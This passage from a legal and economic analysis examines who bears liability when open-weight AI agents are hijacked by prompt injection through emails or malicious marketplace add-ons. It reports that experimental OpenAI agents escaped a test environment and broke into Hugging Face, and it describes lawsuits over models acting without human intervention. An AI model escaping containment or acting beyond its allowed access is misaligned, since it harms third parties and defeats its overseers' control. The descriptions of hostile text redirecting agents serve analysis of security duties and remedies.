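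*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) favours A. A New Jersey court had released a man before trial after assessing his risk with a charitable foundation's free scoring formula. Days later he allegedly killed Christian Rodgers, whose mother sued the foundation. A federal appeals court held that the formula wasn't a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed. Free model weights are also a large set of numbers used to calculate an output. However, the decision isn't binding precedent, and the formula only advised judges, whereas a model in a scaffold triggers actions.

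*Garcia v. Character Technologies* points the other way. A mother sued over a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. The second ruling matters more for A because it suggests that a company can be liable for its contribution to an AI product that someone else sells. But the mother alleged that Google was closely involved with the app, and A may never have heard of C. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

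Claimants now often plead both strict product liability and negligence. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges defective design and failure to warn under each theory. Persuading a court that software is a product wouldn't solve the main problem for the bookkeeper's client, because strict liability in the US generally doesn't cover pure economic loss either.

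### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco and are likely to influence how courts treat agents generally.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. It relied on AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wasn't the victim of the attack, and it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have suffered some loss of its own. To meet that requirement, LASST said its staff had diverted dozens of hours to dealing with the incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely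 without merit".

On 12 November, four other nonprofits brought a similar case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The defendants include Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. The nonprofits complain of incidents in which the companies' models acted without human intervention, so the case isn't about open weights, even though Meta is a defendant.

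California itself sued OpenAI four days later for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants an injunction, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and an order for OpenAI to give up profits (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment.

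The bookkeeper's case differs from OpenAI's. No outsider planted instructions for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI made the models, ran them, decided which safeguards to remove, and could have stopped them, so it had the roles of A, B, C and the end user. With a downloaded agent, those roles are split among people who may never have met. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore be a better precedent against someone who runs an agent than against someone who only published its weights. None of the plaintiffs in the three suits is seeking compensation for a victim, so a court won't have to decide how to divide a loss.

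The claims about hacking are even less useful to the client. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports its allegation that OpenAI staff either knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the federal hacking statute could apply to a company whose agent acted without instructions. That statute requires intent, which in a hijack lies with the attacker, since neither C nor the bookkeeper meant to break into any system.

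Anthropic also warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### New statutes, bills and a withdrawn directive

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that it will never take effect because the governor signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law covers technology that influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), so it does not cover an agent that answers a bookkeeper's email.

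Under the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a court that hears a discrimination claim must allocate fault between the developer and the deployer, the business that uses the technology, according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The law also voids many contract terms that would make one party cover liability for the other's discrimination.

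Under a similar rule for hijacks, A's liability would depend heavily on its marketing. A releaser that promotes its weights for email agents would be exposed to liability, while one that calls them a research model might avoid it. Meta's indemnity clause could also be void in such a case. But Colorado's law creates no new right to sue and does not change product liability.

Congress has considered bills that would expand AI developers' liability and others that would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. As introduced, it also covers financial and reputational injury, so it could help the victim of a leak more than the PLD does. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when licensed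 professionals use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. According to Axios, the main federal AI-specific law so far is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness led to what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Without the directive, claimants lose some help in proving causation, but it wouldn't have created a duty or a type of damage that national law didn't already recognise.

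The client's claim therefore depends on national law. In Germany, the client could argue that the leak violated the general right of personality, which courts protect against serious intrusions. Another German rule makes people liable for breaking a law meant to protect individuals, and it can cover pure economic loss. The CRA leaves open whether its security requirements count as such a law. If German courts decide that they do, the client would have a viable claim against C for the money the fraudster took.

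### Who should be liable for insecure software

Writers on software security have argued for decades about whether the law is too lenient on software makers. The Biden administration took the view that it was in its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for placing responsibility on the "stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", not on end users or the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. The strategy proposed a law that would stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting companies that develop software securely.

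Congress had passed no such law by the time Biden left office in January 2025. That June, President Trump removed parts of a Biden order that would have required federal suppliers to give more proof of secure development. The EU's CRA is now closer to the strategy's division of responsibility than anything in US law, because it places most duties on C and few on B.

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma gives a fuller argument for protecting open-source developers in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023). Sharma regards open-source code as shared infrastructure that everyone uses and hardly anyone pays to maintain. When researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j in 2021, companies worldwide discovered that they depended on a free tool maintained by a few volunteers. Making volunteers liable wouldn't produce better code, because they could stop publishing. The companies that profit from the code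 have the money to check and maintain it, so the law should push them to.

This is convincing for B but much less so for A. A company that spends millions on training a model is hardly comparable to a group of overworked volunteers, and it may be far richer than C. The wording of the 2023 strategy would still protect the company if its weights counted as an open-source component. The approach also needs a commercial user in the chain to take responsibility, and for a home-made agent that can only be the bookkeeper.

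The security expert Dan Geer would instead make liability depend on what the maker gives users. He set out this proposal, which builds on an idea of the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp, in a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. Software makers could limit their liability to a refund by delivering "complete and buildable source code" and letting users disable any part of it. Otherwise they would be liable for whatever damage the software causes in normal use. The reasoning is that users who can inspect and repair a program can protect themselves, so the maker should bear the risk only if it withholds that ability.

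B's scaffold easily meets this condition, but A's weights probably don't, because nobody can rebuild a model without the training code and data. A few releasers, such as the research institute Ai2 with its OLMo models, publish those too, and they have a better case. A could reply that Geer cares about repair, and that users can retrain the weights. But the bookkeeper can't remove the model's tendency to obey strangers by deleting part of the file, and even specialists have trouble training it out.

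The main problem with Geer's proposal is that access to code doesn't mean anyone has read it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used OpenSSL program, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. The client, unlike the bookkeeper, also had no chance to look at B's code. Another problem is that a refund is worth nothing when the program was free.

Both proposals mainly address who should pay. The law professor Bryan Choi is more interested in how a court should recognise careless work. In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Choi argues that software is so complex that even good developers produce serious bugs, and that experts disagree about the right way to build it. Courts face similar uncertainty when a patient dies, and they judge the doctor by what competent doctors customarily do. Choi wants them to judge software developers the same way.

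B would benefit from this, since a jury could not use hindsight to condemn a reasonable design that many good developers use. But medicine has licences, training requirements and professional bodies, while anyone can publish a scaffold. If most scaffolds run commands without asking, a rule based on custom could protect the practice that caused the harm, a result the judges in the tugboat case refused to allow.

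In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi suggests that strict liability suits AI models better for now, because society can still do without AI more easily than without software. Courts could relax the rule as AI becomes essential and experts work out good practice. On this view, B could face a lenient standard and A a strict one for the same hijack. But the premise that society can more easily do without AI is already weaker, now that more than a billion people use it.

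In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Jim Dempsey, who writes on cybersecurity law, proposes that the law list specific flaws no product should have, such as a built-in default password, and hold a maker liable if its product has a listed flaw. For flaws that are harder to find, a maker could earn a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, by following a recognised process for secure development.

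This suits hijacks better than the other proposals because it separates avoidable mistakes from the unsolved problem. The list could include an agent that can send any file to any address without a check, but not a model that is hijacked by a clever new injection, since that sometimes happens to every model. C would know in advance what it had to do, and a judge wouldn't have to become an expert on language models.

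But someone has to keep the list up to date, and attacks on agents change faster than legislation does. A safe harbour based on process can also reward paperwork rather than security. C might follow every recommended step, ship an agent that strangers can still hijack, and owe the client nothing. Dempsey accepts that result because perfect software doesn't exist. The client would then bear the loss unless the bookkeeper had been careless.

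## The rules applied to five deployments

Who has to pay for a hijack depends heavily on who assembled the agent and what they were using it for. Suppose the malicious email arrives in five different settings, all in the EU in 2028. Everyone involved first supplied their current versions that year, and every EU country has put the PLD into its own law, so the CRA and the PLD apply in full. Some answers follow from the wording of the law. Others are only likely, because they rely on the most convincing reading, and some are open, because a court could reasonably go either way.

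### A hobbyist's home-made agent

A hobbyist connects A's free weights to a scaffold that volunteers maintain, and lets the agent sort personal email. The agent is hijacked and sends a friend's emails to a stranger.

Hardly anyone had a legal duty to prevent this. The hobbyist has no duties under the CRA because they supply nothing to anyone. The volunteers have none either, as long as they don't monetise the scaffold and no organisation acts as its steward. Both of these points are settled, but it is still open whether A had a duty, because that depends on whether weights count as software and whether A's release was commercial.

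The friend probably can't use the GDPR, because private email is a household activity, and the PLD doesn't cover leaks. That leaves a claim against the hobbyist for carelessness under national law, and its outcome is uncertain. Letters about a divorce are very private, but the friend would still have to show that an ordinary person should have known not to connect the agent to a mailbox.

If the agent also deletes family photos, it is settled that the volunteers owe nothing. Whether A is liable is an open question. It might be, but only if its release was commercial and weights count as a product. If some of the photos belonged to the friend, the friend couldn't sue the hobbyist as the agent's manufacturer, because EU rules cover a home-made product only if someone uses it commercially.

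Nobody is likely to pay. The friend's best hope may be the hobbyist's household liability insurance, if the hobbyist has any and it covers data leaks.

### A bookkeeper's home-made agent

If a bookkeeper assembles the same agent and uses it for clients, a client whose data leaks is much better off than the friend was. It is settled that the bookkeeper is a controller who must keep the data secure under the GDPR, and that the client can sue over the leak. The client is also likely to win, because the bookkeeper will find it hard to prove that an agent that could read the inbox and the tax folder and send email was appropriately secure.

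The GDPR also covers deletion, because its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental or unlawful destruction. A client whose receipts disappear can therefore probably claim from the bookkeeper for any resulting harm. The PLD would be less useful, since the receipts are probably professional data. If the bookkeeper's own family photos are deleted, the only possible defendant is A (open).

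A client who develops a certified illness might also be able to sue the bookkeeper as the agent's manufacturer (open). The claim matters only if the bookkeeper was careful enough to avoid liability under the GDPR, and an agent with safeguards that good may not be defective.

The bookkeeper is therefore likely to pay, if they can. Suppose the folder holds files on 200 clients. The clients could claim a total of €20,000 at €100 each, the amount Germany's Federal Court of Justice once suggested for loss of control over personal data. A small business might survive that. If fraudsters also took €5,000 from each of 20 clients, the total would rise to €120,000. A self-employed bookkeeper would have to pay that from personal savings unless professional insurance covered it.

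### A computer sold with the agent installed

A company now sells a small desktop computer under its own brand, with A's weights and B's scaffold installed, and advertises it as an office assistant. The bookkeeper buys one.

The company is the manufacturer under both laws (settled). According to the law firm CMS, it makes little legal difference whether a business builds a commercial model or a free one into its product. The company has to check the model file as well as how the model behaves. CMS mentions about 100 models on a large public repository that ran malicious code when loaded.

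The company probably couldn't avoid its duties by selling the computer without the agent and having the buyer download the agent later. Under the European Commission's March draft guidance, software that a device needs for its intended functions is part of the product, even if the user gets it separately. The draft's example is a printer and its drivers.

Because the company sells hardware, it also can't rely on an old release date to avoid the CRA. When a company supplies software by download, the date of the version decides whether the CRA applies. The draft limits this rule to standalone software supplied digitally, so each computer counts separately. A computer first supplied in 2028 has to comply even if its weights date from 2025. Under Recital 38 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the CRA's official text, each unit should have all available security patches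 when it is first supplied. The company should therefore update any computers that have spent a year in its warehouse before shipping them.

If a client's file leaks, it is settled that the client can still sue the bookkeeper under the GDPR. Whether a negligence claim against the company would succeed is unsettled, but the client would have a better chance than against A or B, because the company chose the settings and advertised the agent to offices.

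The bookkeeper now has a seller to claim against. A bookkeeper who bought the computer directly from the company and has compensated clients can try to recover that money for breach of contract. In Germany, the company would have to prove that it wasn't at fault, which would be difficult if it shipped the agent with the sandbox off. Its standard terms might limit the amount it owes, but not if it was grossly negligent. The bookkeeper is likely to recover at least part of the loss.

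If the agent deletes the bookkeeper's family photos, it is settled that the company is the right defendant under the PLD, and the company will likely have to pay if the agent could delete any file without a check. If the agent ruins the computer, the PLD doesn't cover the cost of a new one, because the computer is the defective product. The PLD would have covered a laptop that the bookkeeper already owned and also used at home.

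### When the attack comes through an add-on

Suppose the hostile text is in an invoice-reading add-on that the bookkeeper installed on the branded computer. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, consist largely of written instructions for the agent on how to do a task. People can publish them on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace.

Attackers exploited ClawHub on a large scale in early 2026. Koi Security began auditing it in late January and disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February. According to *ASTELD* (2026), the first audit found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or about 12%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes add-ons that posed as tools for trading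 cryptocurrency or managing social media. The attackers wanted to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They needed only an account more than a week old to publish an add-on, and the marketplace didn't verify who they were.

OpenClaw later adopted malware scanning, but *ASTELD* argues that scanners made for code can't reliably catch an attack written in plain language. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 38% of the add-ons they had all checked (23,702 of 61,990). User reviews can't make up for this, because 78% of add-ons had no stars or comments. News coverage of the problem continued in November with Pogorelec's (2026) *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

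An author who plants an attack on purpose is liable under national law (settled), but the victim may never identify the author. An honest author can also cause a leak, for example if the invoice add-on looks up exchange rates on a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions. If the author shares the add-on as an unpaid hobby, the CRA and the PLD probably don't apply.

If the author sells the add-on, whether they are a manufacturer depends on what it contains. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final CRA guidance counts software that runs on the user's device, such as a browser extension, as a product. An add-on with its own program code is much the same, so its author is likely a manufacturer. But some add-ons may contain only English sentences, and it is unsettled whether those are "computer code".

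The marketplace probably owes the victim nothing at first. Like a site that hosts models, it usually falls outside both the CRA and the PLD. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also protects a host from damages over users' uploads until the host learns of illegal content and fails to remove it promptly. A marketplace that left the malicious add-ons up after Koi had identified them would lose this protection. Even then, the victim would need a national rule, such as negligence, that makes the marketplace liable (open).

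The computer company is a better target. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), OpenClaw comes with the ClawHub add-on marketplace switched on, whereas users of two related projects, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, have to install the connection to it themselves. If the company keeps OpenClaw's default, a court could find that the add-ons are within its control and hold it liable for their defects (open). Even if the court didn't, an agent that lets any stranger's add-on delete files is probably defective itself. The company could have switched the marketplace off or offered only add-ons it had tested.

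The client would still sue the bookkeeper over leaked data. The bookkeeper would also find it harder to prove that the security was appropriate, because they had installed an unreviewed add-on from an unknown author.

### An employee's unapproved agent

An assistant at an accounting firm wants to get through email faster and installs C's packaged agent on a work laptop without permission. An email hijacks the agent, and a client's tax file leaks.

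It is settled that the firm, as controller, had to secure the data. Article 32 of the GDPR also requires it to take steps to ensure that staff handle personal data only on its instructions. C had a manufacturer's duties under the CRA, and the employer's lack of consent doesn't change them.

The firm will say the assistant broke the rules. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar excuse in *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), C-741/21, in which a legal database company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected. The company blamed an employee for not following its instructions. The Court held that a controller can't escape liability merely by blaming a failure by someone acting under its authority.

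The client is therefore likely to win, unless the firm can prove that it did what was reasonably expected of it. A ban in the staff handbook won't help much if everyone can install whatever they like. A firm that blocks unapproved programs has a better defence, especially if the assistant made an effort to get around the block (open). But the firm can't easily claim that nobody warned it, since the title of Perry's (2026) article, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, is itself a sufficient warning.

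The answer would probably change if the assistant had used the agent to copy the client list for a private business, because the assistant would then be a controller too. English law on employers' liability has a similar limit. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. An assistant who uses an agent to answer email faster is doing the firm's work, and employers are normally liable when employees do that work badly.

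The firm may want to recover the money from the assistant, but German courts limit such claims. An employee owes the employer nothing for slight carelessness, a share of the loss for ordinary carelessness and usually all of it for gross negligence. Ignoring a clear ban on agents could well be gross negligence, but an assistant's salary won't cover a large loss, so the firm or its insurer is likely to pay in the end.

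If the agent deletes the firm's own records, the PLD doesn't cover the loss, because the records are professional data. A colleague who kept family photos on the same laptop can claim from C if C's agent is defective (likely). The assistant's disobedience doesn't reduce that claim, because the assistant is a third party.

It may reduce the claim if the photos belong to a self-employed accountant who employs the assistant, because the accountant may have to answer for an employee's fault (open).

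### A retrained model that is easier to hijack

A three-person firm trains A's weights further on invoices and sells the retrained model as part of an agent. The training has made the model easier to hijack, but the firm never tested for this.

The firm is the manufacturer of the agent (settled). If it sold only the retrained weights, its duties under the CRA would depend on whether weights are software (open), though the supply would clearly be commercial. CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of a substantial modification, and such a modification would make the firm a manufacturer under the article reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*. Even if A's free weights were never on the market, so that there was no product to modify, the firm would still be the first manufacturer of what it sells.

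Under the AI Act, a company that retrains a model is generally presumed to be the provider of a new one only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training's computing power, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A small firm's retraining would use far less. A short training run could therefore give the firm a manufacturer's duties under the CRA but none of a model provider's duties under the AI Act. The CRA's approach suits this problem better, because even a little training can weaken a model's resistance to hijacking.

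When a customer's agent leaks a client's file, it is settled law that the client can sue the customer under the GDPR. Whether a negligence claim against the firm would succeed is unsettled, but causation is easier to prove than in most claims against makers. An expert can run the email through both A's original model and the retrained one. If the attack works in 5 of 100 runs on the original and 60 of 100 on the retrained model, the retraining probably caused the leak. The customer is likely to pay the client and can then try to recover the money from the firm for breach of contract.

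If the agent deletes the customer's family photos, the firm is likely liable under the PLD. A has a good defence if the email would not have hijacked A's original model, because the defect then didn't exist when A released the weights. The defence is much weaker if the original was also vulnerable to the email.

### Where the money runs out

The hobbyist's friend probably has no solvent party to claim from, because there is no business behind the agent and the hobbyist may owe nothing. The client of the bookkeeper with the home-made agent is in the same position if the claims bankrupt the bookkeeper, who has no seller to recover the money from. So is anyone whose photos were deleted if the three-person firm goes bankrupt. A German limited company can start with €25,000 in capital, and neither the CRA nor the PLD requires manufacturers to buy liability insurance.

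A shop that sold the firm's agent wouldn't have to pay compensation in the firm's place. Distributors are liable under the PLD when nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, not when that company has run out of money. Article 8(5) allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims left unpaid but doesn't oblige them to, and a leak by itself wouldn't qualify.

If someone's agent is hijacked in early December 2026, the answers about leaks are mostly the same, because the GDPR already applies. Those about deleted photos are worse for the victim, because the 1985 directive doesn't list data among the things it protects. The computer company, C and the three-person firm already have to report exploited vulnerabilities, but they don't yet have to meet the CRA's security requirements.

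| Case | Who had a security duty | Who can be sued for the leak | Who can be sued for deleted private files | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's home-made agent | Not the hobbyist or the volunteers (settled); A (open) | The hobbyist, for carelessness (open) | A (open) | Nobody |
| Bookkeeper's home-made agent | The bookkeeper (settled); A (open) | The bookkeeper (settled) | The bookkeeper, for clients' personal data (likely); A, for the bookkeeper's own photos (open) | The bookkeeper, if solvent or insured |
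| Branded computer | The company and the bookkeeper (settled) | The bookkeeper (settled); the company, for negligence (open) | The company (settled) | The bookkeeper for the leak, with some of the money back from the company; the company for the files |
| Employee's unapproved agent | The employer and C (settled) | The employer (likely) | C (likely) | The employer for the leak; C for the files |
| Retrained model sold in an agent | The firm and its business customer (settled) | The customer (settled); the firm, for negligence (open) | The firm (likely); A (open) | The customer for the leak; the firm for the files, if solvent |

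## Arguments for placing the cost on one party or another

Under current law the bookkeeper usually pays for a leak, even though A, B and C could often have prevented it for less. Economists who study accident law judge such an arrangement by its total cost, which is what everyone spends on precautions plus the harm that still occurs. Fairness can support a different arrangement, since a client who did nothing wrong has a strong claim to compensation even if paying it prevents no future leaks.

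### When a precaution is worth its cost

Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, it is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore, and then sank. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. The owner was itself seeking compensation, so from the start the formula applied to victims as well as to the people they sue.

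If an agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a €20,000 leak, P × L is €200, and a precaution that rules out the leak is worth up to €200 a year. Most precautions only make a leak less likely, so each is worth up to the amount by which it reduces that €200.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi looked for the party that could avoid an accident most cheaply, now known as the least-cost avoider. If a driver could prevent an accident for €10 and a cyclist could prevent it for €20, only the driver should act. But the economist Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that this reasoning assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, which nobody in the bookkeeper's case can do.

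Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which both the injurer and the victim should take care. An accident that costs 100 has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. If only the injurer takes care, the total cost falls to 13, and if only the victim does, it falls to 14. If both do, it falls to 11, so looking for a single least-cost avoider would miss the best result.

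### A worked example

Suppose a hijackable agent causes an expected loss of €200 per installation per year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Three precautions are available, and each removes a share of whatever risk the others leave:

- A gate in the scaffold, meaning a fixed check on each outgoing action, costs €5 and removes 75%.
- Training by the weight releaser costs €2 per installation and removes half.
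- Checking each action by hand takes €60 of the user's time and removes half.

| Precautions | Cost | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €200 | €200 |
| User checking | €60 | €100 | €160 |
| Training | €2 | €100 | €102 |
| Gate | €5 | €50 | €55 |
| Training and user checking | €62 | €50 | €112 |
| Gate and user checking | €65 | €25 | €90 |
| **Gate and training** | **€7** | **€25** | **€32** |
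| All three | €67 | €12.50 | €79.50 |

The gate is the best place to start because it costs €5 and cuts the expected loss from €200 to €50. Training costs another €2 and cuts the loss to €25. Checking by hand would cut it to €12.50, but that saving doesn't justify the €60 cost. The best combination is therefore the gate plus training, for a total of €32 including the remaining expected loss.

If only the user responds, the total is €160. If the releaser does nothing and the scaffold still has its gate, the total is €55, which is €23 more than if someone had spent €2.

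Whether the user is careless depends on what the other parties have done. Without a gate or training, checking costs €60 and prevents €100 of expected loss, so a bookkeeper who doesn't check is careless under the Hand formula. With both in place, skipping the check is reasonable. A court that looks only at the bookkeeper's conduct could blame the bookkeeper for not making up for C's decision to ship without a gate.

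The formula also doesn't determine who should bear the remaining €25. In Shavell's models, negligence and strict liability can both lead makers to take the right precautions. Under negligence, makers who have taken them owe nothing, so the victims bear the €25. Under strict liability, the makers pay it. A company that charges for its product can add the €25 to the price, which discourages people who would gain little from the product, but a free model has no price to raise. Strict liability also needs a defence based on the victim's carelessness, because a bookkeeper who was sure of full compensation would have little reason to be careful.

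The answer changes if the user has a cheaper precaution. Suppose the bookkeeper could halve the risk by opening one client's folder at a time, at a cost of €10 a year in inconvenience. This would be worth doing even with the gate and training in place, since it prevents €12.50 in expected losses and brings the total down to €29.50. That is a good reason to make users responsible for what they connect to an agent, but not for supervising its every step.

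With the gate and training in place, checking by hand pays for itself once the original expected loss exceeds €960. A divorce lawyer, with more at stake, might therefore be right to approve every email even if a bookkeeper isn't.

The case for training is weaker than it appears in the table. In tests, models that resisted nearly every fixed attack failed against attackers who adapted. If training removed less than 4% of the risk that gets past the gate, it wouldn't be worth even €2 per installation. The €2 figure also assumes a popular model, such as one with €200,000 of training spread over 100,000 installations. With 5,000 installations, the same training would cost €40 per installation and save only €25.

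With training in place, the gate prevents €75 of loss, so it isn't worth having if its total cost, including the useful tasks it blocks, exceeds €75.

### Vendor liability, patching costs and standards

The worked example assumes that people respond to liability only by taking precautions. A software company can also respond by raising its price and selling to fewer people. August and Tunca (2011) account for this response in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* In their model, a vendor sells software to many users, who decide whether to install its patches. Patching takes users time and money, and each user who doesn't patch makes attacks more likely for everyone else. Some attacks are zero-days, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

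August and Tunca compared three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor pays some or all of users' losses from zero-day attacks. Under patch liability, it pays some or all of what users spend on patching. Under a security standard, the government requires a minimum investment in security. The table gives their results for the long run, when the vendor has time to make its software more secure.

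| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Loss liability | Can increase security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Patch liability | Full liability can be the best level | Partial liability helps if patching is cheap; ineffective if patching is expensive |
| Security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than partial patch liability, unless patching is expensive |

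August's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, recommends that governments avoid loss liability for software whose users share each other's risks. August explains that even when loss liability leads the vendor to invest more in security, the vendor tends to raise prices to limit its exposure, and people who would have benefited from the software go without it.

Prompt injection is much like a zero-day attack that no patch fully stops, so the right-hand column fits it better. Making A pay for every loss would then do little good, and helping users with the cost of updates would do more. But this depends on updates being cheap. Installing a new version of the scaffold takes a few minutes, while a more resistant model may need a new graphics card. If attacks are common and updates are expensive, neither kind of liability works well in the model.

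Ordinary bugs in the scaffold belong in the left-hand column because B can fix them before many attackers find them. Standards work well for the cases in that column, which is a point in favour of the CRA. The CRA's rule on free security updates also shifts a little of the cost of patching to C.

However, August and Tunca's model leaves out the bookkeeper's client. The victims in their model are the vendor's customers, who chose the software and can patch it. The client didn't choose the software and can't patch it, so a rule that keeps agents cheap for bookkeepers may do so at the client's expense. In addition, A can't raise the price of a free model, so it can limit its exposure only by writing a restrictive licence or by no longer publishing.

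Partial liability is a possible compromise. Lam (2015) shows that a minimum security standard can produce the efficient result when the firm also pays part of the customer's loss. C's position in the EU looks somewhat similar, because C has to meet the CRA's standard and pay for some kinds of damage. But C usually pays close to none of the loss from leaks, which is hard to call partial liability.

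### The case for charging weight releasers

Relatively few organisations can train a capable model, and improving one model's training protects everyone who downloads it. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility for harm from AI, and that companies that host and deploy models should share it when their choices contribute. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes many similar proposals to make developers of ordinary software pay when hackers exploit their mistakes.

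The main objection is that A has far less control than a lab that hosts its own model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that it is unclear who should be responsible for an open-weight model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. In the worked example, A can at best halve the risk. A gives its product away, yet if it had to pay for the remaining losses and nobody else took precautions, each installation would cost it €102 a year.

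This is a good objection to making the releaser pay for everything, but not to making it pay for carelessness. A releaser that could have halved the risk for €2 and did not has little reason to object to paying for some of the losses.

### Whether liability would stop open releases

Releasers might respond to liability by keeping their weights private. Yao repeats a common version of this worry, that unpredictable liability discourages innovation, but supports it with earlier legal scholarship instead of data. No published study appears to have measured whether liability reduces open-weight releases. Measuring this would still be hard, because the PLD's new rules are recent and courts have decided very little about open models.

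The indirect evidence is mixed. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. This shows that a large company will restrict a release for legal reasons, although Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about using personal data for training. On the other hand, companies kept publishing strong open-weight models throughout 2026, two years after the EU adopted the Product Liability Directive. They may have decided that the risk was small, or that the directive didn't cover them.

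The most relevant measurement comes from medical implants. Around 1990, US companies that supplied ordinary plastics for implants faced many lawsuits over defective jaw implants that other firms had made. Several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because the sales were tiny compared with the legal risk. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant innovation fell sharply afterwards. A similarly supplies a general-purpose component and earns little or nothing from any particular use. But unlike a plastics supplier, which could do little about the design of a jaw implant, A can train its model to resist injection.

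The type of liability can determine whether A keeps publishing. Suppose each installation is worth €300 a year to its user but only €5 to A, in publicity and paid business, and that the expected loss with a gate and training is €25. Under strict liability for all of that loss, A earns €5, spends €2 on training and pays €25, so it loses €22 per installation and stops publishing. Users then lose something worth far more than the harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, A spends the €2, owes nothing further and comes out €3 ahead. The worry that liability will discourage open releases is therefore a strong argument against making A pay for every leak, but a much weaker one against making it pay for leaks that reasonable training would have prevented.

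### The case for charging integrators

C can install the gate, choose the model and test the two together. It also has revenue from customers, which it can use to pay compensation. Chinmayi Sharma argues that companies should be made to check the open-source code they profit from, and her argument fits C well. C may also be able to pass part of the cost to A. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer of a model and the company that deploys it are usually both corporations, which can agree in a contract how to share the liability.

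In the worked example, such a contract would be easy to reach. If C had to pay for all leaks, A's training would save C €25 per installation and cost A only €2. C could pay A €10 for the training, and both would be better off without the law having to make A liable.

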